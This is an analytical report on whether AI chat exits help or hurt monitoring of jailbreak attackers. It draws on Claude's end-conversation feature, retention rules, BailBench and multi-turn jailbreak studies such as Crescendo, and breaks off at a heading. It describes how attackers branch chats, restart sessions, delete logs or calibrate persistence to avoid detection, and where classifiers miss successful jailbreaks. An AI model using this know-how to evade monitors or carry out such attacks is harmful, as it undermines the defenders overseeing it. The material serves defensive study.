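# Does letting AI models end hostile conversations help or hurt the monitoring of persistent attackers?

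## How AI models end hostile conversations

Some AI chatbots can end a conversation when a user keeps abusing the model or asking for help that the provider prohibits. The user can then send no more messages in that conversation. Microsoft's Bing Chat had this ability in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a more restrained version in August 2025, and in November 2026 it made the feature its main means of enforcing a new rule against cruelty to its models. Providers also monitor their services for people who repeatedly try to misuse them, and ending a conversation changes what that monitoring can detect.

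Suppose a user asks Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claude declines and offers help with backups instead. The user rewords the request three times, adding more insults each time. Claude warns that it will close the chat if this continues. The user continues, so Claude closes the chat. A notice appears with a button below it for starting a new chat. The user presses the button and asks for ransomware again, and the model in the new chat has none of the earlier messages. This example is hypothetical, and the only one Anthropic showed at launch was a demonstration that a user had requested.

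Ending a conversation this way raises two worries for the people who defend the service. The first is lost data. If the chat had stayed open, the user might have sent another twenty messages, which would have shown how the attempt escalates and what the user tries after each failure. The second is displacement, where an attacker moves to another session, account or service instead of stopping. The defenders then have two short records with nothing obvious to connect them. Ending the conversation could also help the defenders. Providers handle far more conversations than their staff can read, and closing one marks it as unusual, so staff may read an attack that would otherwise have gone unread.

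### Refusal, exit and ban

A session is one conversation with its own context, the text the model takes into account when it writes a reply. A new session starts without the earlier messages. However, Claude has an optional memory that can carry context between chats, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*.

A model refuses when it declines a request but leaves the conversation open, and exits when it closes the conversation. A ban is when the provider closes the user's account. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied when language models choose to exit, which they call a "bail", in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*. They found that exits and refusals overlap, but that a model will sometimes leave a conversation in which it would not have refused anything.

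| Response | What the user sees | What the user can do in that session | What the user can do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A reply that declines the request | Keep writing | Everything, as before |
| Exit (Claude's version) | A notice that Claude has ended the chat | Send nothing new, but edit and retry earlier messages | Start a fresh session at once |
| Ban | Loss of access to the account | Nothing | Try another account or another service |

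Refusals, exits and bans also differ in who acts. The model itself refuses or exits during a conversation, based only on that conversation. The company imposes bans, and it can look at everything an account has done. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and Anthropic may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects a violation. Anthropic also runs automatic safeguards that block particular outputs as the model produces them. These blocks are not exits, and Anthropic says that triggering one does not by itself indicate a violation.

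A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak spread over several messages in one conversation is a multi-turn attack. A persistent attacker is a person or program that keeps trying to get prohibited help after a refusal. Many persistent attackers are presumably polite, since politeness is easy and might work, while someone who insults a chatbot for amusement may want nothing from it. Claude's ability to end conversations covers both persistent attackers and abusive users, but the 2026 rule on cruelty mainly covers abusive users.

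### How Claude closes a chat

Ensign and colleagues compared three ways for a model to signal that it is leaving a conversation. With a bail tool, the model calls a function that the software provides. With a bail string, the model writes an agreed phrase. With a bail prompt, the software inserts a temporary question asking whether the model wants to leave. The tool and the string take little computation, but a model can lose track of them as a conversation grows long. The prompt avoids that problem but takes more computation and has a false-positive rate that the researchers put at 22%.

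Claude can end conversations by using a tool. Ensign and colleagues list weakness over long contexts as a general drawback of this method, though it may or may not affect Claude in practice. This weakness would be a particular problem for defenders because multi-turn attacks are long.

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude first refuses and tries to steer the conversation somewhere useful. Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 announcement that Claude may end the chat only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains. The instructions that came with the tool in July 2025, which Ensign and colleagues summarise, also require Claude to give an explicit warning before it ends the chat. Claude does not ask a hostile user for confirmation, but when a user asks it to end a chat, it first has them confirm that they understand the closure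 is permanent.

Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The tool instructions are broader and rule out ending it in cases of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 showed a consistent aversion in testing to some requests, including attempts to get information that would enable large-scale violence or terrorism. Yet if the person asking seems about to commit violence, Claude is supposed to stay, so the rule may cover some of the attackers whom defenders would most like to keep monitoring. How Claude should distinguish a request for dangerous knowledge from a sign of imminent violence seems to be left to its judgment in each case.

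When Claude ends a chat, the user sees a notice, repeated in a bar at the bottom beside buttons for starting a new chat and giving feedback. The user cannot send new messages in that chat but can edit and retry earlier ones, which creates a new branch of the conversation. Anthropic added branching so that people would not lose long-running conversations that mattered to them. The user can also start a new chat immediately, and other chats on the account are unaffected.

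For a multi-turn attacker, the ability to branch a conversation probably matters more than the ability to start a new one. A new chat discards what the attacker built up over earlier messages, but a branch keeps everything above the edited message. Ending a conversation can therefore stop one line of attack while leaving most of the groundwork in place. Branches can also help defenders, because they share an opening and an account. If the provider stores both branches, they should be much easier to connect than two unrelated chats.

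Claude's threshold for ending a conversation seems to be high. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that a journalist at The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending one in 2025, and the model kept chatting. This result is consistent with Anthropic reserving the feature for extreme cases, but one informal attempt doesn't show how a determined attacker would fare.

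Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly for model welfare, in case AI systems have interests that people can harm. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company tested the model's preferences and reported that it strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it. These behaviours arose mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals. Anthropic says it remains highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and presents the feature as a precaution with little downside. Its only comment on security was that the feature has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", which it did not explain.

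A company that set out to study attackers would hardly have designed the exit this way. It would not want the system to warn them, tell them plainly that the model had ended the chat and offer them another. For a company that wants to spare a model a distressing exchange, these are small costs, since that particular exchange is over either way. (The next one may be just as bad, which is a weakness of the design on welfare grounds as well.)

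### The 2026 rule on cruelty

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a revised usage policy, which took effect on November 12. It prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported on October 9 that, according to the company, the rule targets extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". The rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research.

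Several headlines suggested that rude users would now lose their accounts. Wojcik (2026), in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, traced that idea to a general sentence about warnings, suspensions and terminations, which applies to every rule in Anthropic's policy. For the cruelty rule, Anthropic wrote that Claude's ability to end these interactions "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism". A member of its developer team said the same on social media, according to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. Suspension remains possible, but Wojcik found no published report of anyone losing an account under the rule by November 28. The rule was then sixteen days old, and Wojcik searched only briefly.

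The rule on cruelty has less to do with persistent attackers than its news coverage suggests. A person who spends an evening trying to get malware out of Claude has an obvious purpose, so other parts of the policy deal with them. Without prior authorization, users may not instruct the model to produce harmful outputs, and Anthropic names jailbreaking as an example. It also forbids them to create multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around its safeguards, and to return under a different account after a ban. The exemption for testing is therefore narrower than it looks. A researcher who is harsh with Claude for an experiment does not break the rule on cruelty, but still needs permission to attempt a jailbreak.

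Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a second account, but when Claude ends a chat, Anthropic gives the user a button to start a new one. Starting a new chat is the easiest way for an attacker to continue elsewhere, and any user is allowed to do it, although an attacker who tries the same thing again there still breaks the rule against jailbreaking.

At launch in 2025, only Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the feature, in Anthropic's consumer chat products. According to the 2026 announcement, Claude models can now end chats in Claude.ai, the consumer service, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The announcement does not mention the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, although the usage policy applies there too. Wojcik interprets the documents to mean that API users face the general penalties but Claude cannot end their conversations.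 If so, Anthropic's feature does not affect attackers who run scripts against the API, which is probably how automated attempts are made.

Anthropic has told users that the vast majority of them will never notice the feature. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, pointed out that the company had published no figure on how often Claude ends chats, in 2025 or with the new policy, so nobody outside can check the claim. Without that figure, outsiders also can't estimate how many attacks the feature cuts short or how many conversations it would send to a reviewer. Researchers have measured how often other models leave replayed conversations, but the rates vary so much by model and method that they are a poor substitute for Anthropic's own figure.

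### Bing Chat and Auren

Ensign and colleagues found three reasons in earlier accounts for why Microsoft's Bing Chat ended conversations. Sometimes a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, cut the conversation off. The chatbot also had an instruction to stop responding and end the conversation when it was in confrontation, stress or tension with the user. And when it detected adversarial behaviour, it was supposed to disengage gracefully. None of these measures was intended to address welfare. Users complained that Bing Chat ended conversations too often, and Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial outputs.

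Exits are less useful for alerting defenders if a chatbot closes a conversation whenever the tone turns tense. A large share of those exits will involve people who were merely annoyed, and a reviewer will find few attackers among them. Claude's rules should produce fewer and better-founded exits, and they delay an exit until several redirections have failed. By then, the log already contains the original request and the user's responses to each refusal, which is much of what a defender would want to know. An early exit like Bing's would capture less of the attack and give defenders less information about the attacker.

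Auren, a subscription service for personal growth that a separate developer built on Claude, gives the model a tool for blocking a user for a period the model chooses. The block can be permanent, though according to the account that Ensign and colleagues cite, this tends to happen only after abuse or serious violations of the terms of service. Developers can therefore add a way to end conversations to products built on Claude, even where Anthropic supplies none.

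A temporary block like Auren's applies to the user rather than to one conversation, so it is stricter than ending a chat but milder than a ban. While the block lasts, the user cannot simply open another session and try again. But a mistaken block also does more harm to an innocent user, who loses the service for an hour or a week, while a Claude user would lose one chat and could continue in a branch. A block also gives a determined attacker a stronger reason to register a second account or go to another company, and either move deprives defenders of the simplest way to link the old attempts to the new ones. There seems to be no published data on how often blocked Auren users do either.

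### The record, its readers and the attacker's knowledge

Disputes about whether exits help or hurt monitoring tend to run together three quantities that can move in different directions.

Ending a conversation limits what the provider can record, because the user can't send new messages in that session. The method used by Ensign and colleagues shows how much could be lost. They counted the conversations in which a model chose to leave, rather than individual messages, because in some long conversations the model would have left at every step, and a working exit would have ended those at the first. The users in these transcripts kept going, so a real exit would have prevented the later messages. The provider might still have recorded similar material if the user started again on the same service, but it would have lost the continuity between the two conversations.

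Monitoring also depends on how many hostile messages are read, either by a human analyst or by a program that can act on what it finds. A provider may store millions of these messages and examine very few. If ending a conversation after twelve messages brings them to an analyst's attention, those twelve are more useful to a defender than forty that nobody reads. If the exit triggers no review, defenders lose some data and gain nothing. Anthropic's 2025 announcement did not say whether an exit sends the conversation to its Safeguards Team.

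Each refusal shows an attacker that a certain wording failed. Claude's exit reveals more because it comes with a warning beforehand and a clear notice afterwards, which let the attacker work out roughly how much persistence leads to an exit. That could help the attacker stop just short of the limit next time, or it could persuade a half-hearted one to give up. Omitting the warning and notice would teach the attacker less, but it would also be unfair to an ordinary user whose chat Claude closed by mistake and who needs to know what happened.

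No published study appears to have measured whether attackers stop, return in a fresh session or go elsewhere after a model ends their conversation. Ensign and colleagues come closest, but their method could not show how users react to an exit. They took real chats from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, had a different model respond to each user message in turn, and recorded whether it chose to leave. The users had been talking to other chatbots and never saw these exits. To find out how attackers react, a provider would have to compare users whose chats a model closed with similar users whose chats stayed open, and follow both groups into their later sessions. Anthropic could make that comparison from its own logs.

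## What defenders keep and learn from a closed conversation

When Claude closes a chat, Anthropic still has every message the user had sent. We know this because the user can still branch off from those messages. Closing the chat only prevents later turns in it. How much defenders learn from the stored messages depends mostly on whether anything draws their attention to them.

### From the log to a new detector

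Monitoring begins while the conversation is still open. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or trained to detect particular violations. Several can run on the same conversation simultaneously. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can change how Claude answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides its replies. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering at all. By the time Claude ends a hostile chat, these classifiers have presumably checked most of it.

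Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes slower, offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the fact. These can perform better than real-time classifiers because no user is waiting for a reply, so Anthropic can use more computation on each conversation. The company also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an account whose requests look harmless one at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, presented the technique as early research with room to improve.

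An exit might weaken these later checks. If Claude refuses all six messages in a chat and then closes it, the log is short and contains no harmful output. A classifier that looks for harmful output could miss the chat, even though a person reading it would see at once what the user wanted.

People can read very little of this material because there is so much of it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its classifiers must be able to process trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion English words, which would take a full-time reader roughly 25,000 working years at 250 words a minute. Anthropic used to have agreements with some business customers not to store their conversations. When it began storing them for its most capable models, it promised in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that by default no staff could read them. A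 small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic is less specific about consumer chats, where it uses "a combination of automated systems and human review".

A flag also affects whether Anthropic can use a conversation to improve its detectors. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lets the company analyse conversations flagged for safety review and use them to train models for its Trust and Safety team. If every exit raised a flag, Anthropic could review every chat that Claude closed and use it to train new detectors, but the company's launch announcement did not say that exits raise flags.

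### How long the record lasts

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the retention periods for consumer accounts, and Anthropic applies the same periods to flagged chats in its business products.

| Conversation | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | As long as "reasonably necessary"; if the user deletes it, up to 30 more days |
| Flagged chat | Messages for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 years |
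| Consumer chat that the user lets Anthropic train on | Up to 5 years in training systems, with identifying details removed |
| Data associated with user feedback | 5 years |
| Incognito chat in a business product | Up to 30 days, unless flagged |
| Business use of the most capable models | At least 30 days by default |

An attacker can delete a chat as soon as Claude ends it. If the chat wasn't flagged, Anthropic then removes the text within 30 days, so a defender who starts investigating two months later will probably find nothing. If it was flagged, Anthropic can keep the messages for two years and the scores for seven, but defenders can learn little about how an attack escalated from the scores alone. Claude's exit notice also includes a feedback button, and a user who presses it to complain may cause Anthropic to keep the associated data for five years.

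Data retention rules for businesses have changed repeatedly in 2026. Many large customers want zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. In April, Anthropic recorded that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In June, it began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Customers objected, and according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use and prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models.

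Anthropic relented in September, less than three months after the rule took effect. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the logs in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic says this protects customers as well as zero retention would, while still letting it police malicious use. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases. As of November, its *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers' internal applications.

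OpenAI has gone in a similar direction. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and tells OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. Even after a flag, OpenAI's staff can't see the customer's content unless the customer shares it, with a legally required exception for apparent child sexual abuse images. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

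Under arrangements like these, a provider may learn that an attack happened and how serious it was, but not how it unfolded. This loses much more information than an exit does, since an exit leaves the earlier turns available. The two losses seldom occur together, though, because Anthropic itself stores the consumer conversations that Claude can end.

### When the model wants to leave but doesn't refuse

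The argument so far depends on hostile conversations looking hostile, but a successful jailbreak often doesn't, because the model has stopped refusing and the transcript reads like ordinary cooperation. The study by Ensign and colleagues suggests that defenders could still identify some of these conversations by the model's choice to leave.

The researchers tested the tool, the string and the prompt on three open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, by having them continue chats from WildChat and ShareGPT. The models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high, because a different model had written the earlier replies in each transcript. A separate test indicated that this alone can raise the exit rate up to fourfold, though the researchers could not explain why. After correcting for this and for the prompt method's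 false exits, they estimated real rates of 0.06% to 7%.

That range is still too wide to plan the size of a review team. A service with ten million daily conversations would get between 6,000 and 700,000 exits a day.

A second experiment produced a more interesting result for monitoring. Ensign and colleagues built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single requests covering 163 kinds of situation in which some models leave. They took jailbreaks that appeared to work on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and placed each jailbreak and a compliant reply before every request. The jailbreaks tended to reduce refusals, as expected, but they also tended to increase exits. With some jailbreaks, the models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% without a jailbreak.

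A monitor that counts refusals will detect people whose attacks are failing but miss the attacker who has just succeeded, whom defenders most need to find. If a jailbreak suppresses refusals but leaves the model as likely as before, or even more likely, to end the conversation, then an exit without a refusal is a warning that an attack may have succeeded.

Another test in the same study suggests that exits and refusals are partly separate. The researchers examined three versions of Qwen3-8B that other developers had altered to remove refusals. Exits without a refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31% with some of the methods. With the prompt method, however, exits fell in two of the three altered models, so removing refusals can also reduce the tendency to leave.

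A provider could use this signal without closing the conversation by silently recording the model's choice to end it, flagging the chat and letting the user carry on. The log would keep growing, and the attacker would see no notice and have no new reason to open another session. But a jailbroken model might keep giving prohibited help, so the provider would still need to block dangerous output by other means. Silent flagging also fits poorly with Anthropic's welfare reason for the feature, because it would keep the model in a conversation it had chosen to end.

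Claude currently ends a conversation only as a last resort, so a chat it closes will nearly always contain refusals and will usually record a failing attack. Anthropic would need a separate signal with a much lower threshold to find the attacks that are succeeding.

### How far to trust the alarm

The jailbreak result comes from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which were small even in 2025. Ensign and colleagues also ran BailBench on commercial models without jailbreaks, and the median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models and 2.2% for Anthropic's. These results show that larger models sometimes use an exit, but not that a jailbreak makes them use it more.

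The 34% is also an estimate. When a model leaves by calling the tool or writing the string, it may produce nothing else, so there is no reply to check for a refusal. The researchers instead measured refusals in separate runs with no exit available. For each request they multiplied the share of replies without a refusal by the share of runs with an exit, and then averaged over all requests:

P(exit and no refusal) ≈ P(no refusal) × P(exit)

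The multiplication is exact only if exits and refusals occur independently for a given request. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and exits half the time. The formula gives a no-refusal figure of 25%, but the true figure is zero if the model exits only in the runs where it would have refused, and 50% if it exits only in the others. This step affects the size of the no-refusal figure, but not the rise in exits under jailbreaks.

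The exits in the study had no effect, and the researchers told the models so. A model might behave differently if leaving would really cut off the user. This is hardly a weakness for a silent alarm, which would record the exit without affecting the conversation.

A bigger problem is the choice of requests. Each request in BailBench stands alone, and none come from abusive users or people who keep asking after a refusal. The harmful requests are deliberately blatant, and some are "comically evil", so that models would not read them charitably. A careful attacker makes each request look reasonable. Models may exit less often when the harm is hard to see, and exits would then be least useful for detecting the most skilled attackers.

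With the prompt method, Qwen2.5-7B chose to leave 8,319 WildChat conversations, but 1,852 of those exits (22%) were false alarms in which the model misread the question about leaving. It sometimes treated the question as more text to translate or reword when the user had been asking for that, or as the document a user had forgotten to attach. Asking the model to confirm that it wanted to leave caught only 3 of these errors, or 166 when it reasoned in writing first. An extra classifier filtered them well enough for the analysis, but the researchers did not think it was a good solution for a live product.

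The tool and the string produce few false exits and cost little, so a provider would probably prefer them. But Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models tested, rarely used either one to raise an alarm, except under one jailbreak.

Even a genuine exit often has nothing to do with an attack. Models left when a user correctly pointed out a mistake, asked for harmless role-play, wrote about something disgusting or expressed strong emotion. Some left during discussions of writer's block. When the researchers built BailBench, they set aside 3,614 WildChat conversations with sexual content. They also set aside 728 about fish dying from flatulence, which probably came from a single user who was persistent but is unlikely to concern a security team.

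Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a working jailbreak, and the model signals that it would leave in 34% of those and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, these signals would produce 34 true alarms and 999 false ones. A reviewer would find an attack in about one alarm out of thirty, which is a poor rate but about thirty times better than choosing conversations at random. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, the top of the study's corrected range, the reviewer would find an attack in about one alarm out of two hundred. With a rate of 0.06%, the bottom of the range, it would be more than one in three. All of these figures are optimistic because they assume the strongest jailbreak effect in the study.

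An alarm that is false 29 times out of 30 can still be useful if software checks it first. A provider could send every silent exit to its slower offline classifiers and pass only the cases they confirm to a person. This would add little if the classifiers would have caught most of these attacks anyway. There seems to be no published measurement of that overlap, so silent exits are a promising extra signal, but their practical value is unproven.

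### How many examples defenders need

Noticing an attack helps defenders if they can use it to protect against the next one. When a model ends a conversation early, they lose little if that protection requires only a handful of short transcripts, but every missing turn is a real loss if it requires hundreds of long ones.

Research on this goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that providers concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, because people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. To test the idea, the researchers showed five defences a few successful examples of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations for each type, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. The best defence used the variations to retrain an input classifier, a filter that checks a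 user's message before the main model answers it.

With one example of each attack type, this defence cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. It cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 on new, altered versions made to imitate attackers who adapt. These are averages over three target models, including GPT-4o. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. Retraining without the variations left an average attack success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

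Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider can recognise a jailbreak after it succeeds. That is the hard part in practice, and an alarm would help with it. They also warned that fast patching is a poor defence where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because the patch always comes after at least one success.

Anthropic repeated the test on more realistic data for its 2025 safeguards report, using about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking an earlier system. It divided the prompts by date and trained the classifier on variations of the earlier half. The classifier then let through 0.53% of the attacks in the later half, down from 11%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and an hour or two to evaluate, though putting it into service could take days. The update also raised false positives, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of harmless advanced biology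 questions. This is good evidence that defenders can patch quickly and that a patch still works against attacks that people devise later. The test provides little evidence about how few examples would be enough, because the earlier half contained thousands of prompts.

A later paper, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), deals with how to detect unfamiliar attacks in the first place. The researchers found that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of requests disguised in three ways absent from its training data. They then built a much smaller filter that measures how far each message lies from its training data, treats distant messages as possible new attacks and updates itself on them. In their tests, it detected 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks. It reached its best performance against a new attack after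 a median of two update steps, compared with four for LlamaGuard updated the same way. These steps are adjustments to the filter, so they can't be compared directly with the single examples in *Rapid Response*.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most practical evidence. It describes a commercial filter that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated mainly through an automated system since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. The system then generates about 4,000 training samples, checks them, retrains the filter and redeploys it. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

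Thirty examples is more than one, but it is still a small number, and it comes from a working product. Some examples can also come from sources other than watching attackers. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreaks from customers' reports, their own testing, research papers and security forums. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that learns continuously from attacks generated by another AI system and caught 95.0% of unsafe material on average across nine benchmarks. Live attacks remain valuable because a benchmark can't show how a filter will cope with people who are actively adapting to it, but a provider that loses the end of one hostile chat can still learn from these other sources.

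### What the opening turns can teach

These results suggest that, for some attacks, the first few turns probably hold most of the value to defenders, who would lose almost nothing if the model then ended the conversation. If the opening messages reveal the attacker's main idea, a defender can generate variations of it and train against them, and another thirty turns of insults and rewording would add little. Sangfor's system trains only on single requests and single exchanges, so it couldn't directly use the later turns of a long conversation.

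However, an "example" in *Rapid Response* is an attack that worked. When Claude closes a conversation after repeated refusals, usually nothing the user tried has worked yet. The defender can see what the user wanted and which approaches failed, but may not see the approach that would have succeeded three messages later, which is the one the defender would most like to train on. Failed attempts may still be useful. In Anthropic's test, only 11% of the later prompts got past the classifier before the update, so the earlier prompts presumably included many failures too, but Anthropic did not report what the failures contributed.

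The difference matters most for the hardest attacks, where success comes late. In a public challenge that Anthropic described in the same report, 339 testers got past its classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Each of those four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and each spent three hours or more on the last question. If the model had ended the conversation early in an effort like that, defenders would have had a good record of the first attempts but no record of the method that eventually worked. They could still capture that method if the attacker came back and the later session was flagged.

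## Long attacks compared with repeated fresh attempts

How much defenders lose when a model ends a conversation depends on why long attacks succeed. Earlier messages might lead the model to eventually grant a request it would have refused at the start. If so, the last turns show how the attack works, and ending the conversation early stops the attack but also keeps defenders from seeing the turns most useful to them. However, a long conversation also gives the attacker more tries. If the extra tries explain the success, the attacker can make them just as well in new conversations, so ending one does little to stop the attack or hide how it works.

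### Attacks that depend on earlier messages

The best-known gradual attack is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers posted in April 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the prohibited content in small steps, building on the model's replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, automated the attack and tried it on 50 harmful tasks, with ten conversations per task and up to ten rounds per conversation. The attack succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4, and at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks. With Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of conversations, and at least once on all 50 tasks.

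The researchers also tested the effect of removing the first message from a three-message conversation that ends with Llama 2 70B agreeing to write a paragraph containing a swear word. In the full conversation, the model had a 99.9% chance of complying with the last message. Without the first message, the chance fell to 17.3%. The final request was identical, so the difference came from the context. However, the test covers one mild task on one old model, and the researchers inferred compliance from the likely first word of the reply.

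Crescendo also got past circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier research had found that a variety of single-message attacks succeeded against this defence 3.8% of the time on average. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, and the automated scoring did not always match the researchers' definition of success.

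In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims and compared them with single-message attacks that had the same aims. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the conversations grew from two messages to six. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-message conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. A provider that tested its model only with single messages would have thought these categories fairly safe.

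This comparison favours the long attacks, though. Song and colleagues kept a multi-turn attack only if it had worked against a panel of models. A separate program wrote the single-message attacks, apparently without the same selection. Some of the gap may therefore come from the quality of the multi-turn attacks rather than their length.

### How much extra attempts explain

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the largest differences between short and long attacks. Its automated attacker succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 35% of the time with one message and 86% of the time with up to five. But the attacker sends another message only when the previous one has failed, so these figures compare one try with as many as five.

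Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for the effect of extra tries. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. AutoAdv's 35% success rate would become 88% after five attempts, compared with the 86% it achieved in five-message conversations. The 3.8% success rate against circuit breakers would become 54% after 20 attempts, and each Crescendo run in that test could use up to ten turns and ten retries. That close match is partly luck, because many of Crescendo's messages are harmless questions rather than attempts at the prohibited request.

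The formula overestimates how much repetition helps because it treats every request as equally hard. In practice, some requests succeed almost every time and others never do. The table compares the formula with measured results from Russinovich and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, and Song and colleagues, who tested the other two models. The "one long message" attack was the best single-message method that Russinovich and colleagues compared with Crescendo.

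| Attack and target | One attempt | Ten attempts, by the formula | Ten attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo on GPT-4 | 56.2% | 99.97% | 98% |
| One long message on GPT-4 | 37.0% | 99.0% | 86% |
| MultiBreak conversations on Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | Over 99.99% | 93.8% |
| MultiBreak conversations on GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | Over 99.99% | 88.4% |

Allowing ten attempts helped the attacker in every row, including the rows where each attempt was a whole conversation. It also narrowed the gap between Crescendo and the single-message attack from 19 points to 12.

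Crescendo kept some of its advantage when each attack was tried ten times. The single-message attack failed all ten times on seven of the 50 tasks, and Crescendo succeeded on six of those seven. This is the best evidence in the study that a conversation can achieve something that repeating a single-message attack can't, but the comparison was uneven. Ten Crescendo conversations could involve about a hundred messages to the model, while the single-message attack sent ten. The researchers also had to rebuild the single-message attack from its published description and shorten it to fit GPT-4, which may have weakened it.

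AutoAdv probably gained something beyond extra tries too. Song and colleagues ran scripted conversations from their own collection and four older collections up to ten times each. In the seven cases where the success rate was 34% to 44% after one run, it was 50% to 78% after five. AutoAdv's success rate started at 35% and reached 86%. The models and scoring methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AutoAdv's later messages worked better than plain repeats.

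That improvement may not have come from the conversation itself. AutoAdv reads each failed reply, changes its approach and stores what has worked for later attacks, and it could do all of this across five fresh sessions. To separate the effect of the model's context from that of the attacker's learning, researchers would have to give the same attacker five adaptive tries in five new sessions. Reddy and colleagues did not report such a test. This matters for exits because ending a conversation erases the model's context but not what the attacker has learned.

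Repeating a request can sometimes work without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. Their stricter evaluator was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. It found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. If all the requests were equally hard, a 0.7% chance of success per answer would produce that result. The true share may be lower than half, since some answers were incoherent or off topic, and picking the best of 100 answers increases the risk of a false positive.

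The number of tries allowed can change which of two attacks looks stronger. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, on Vicuna 7B, one attack led another by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other could use only one. When each could use up to five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

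### What happens without restarts

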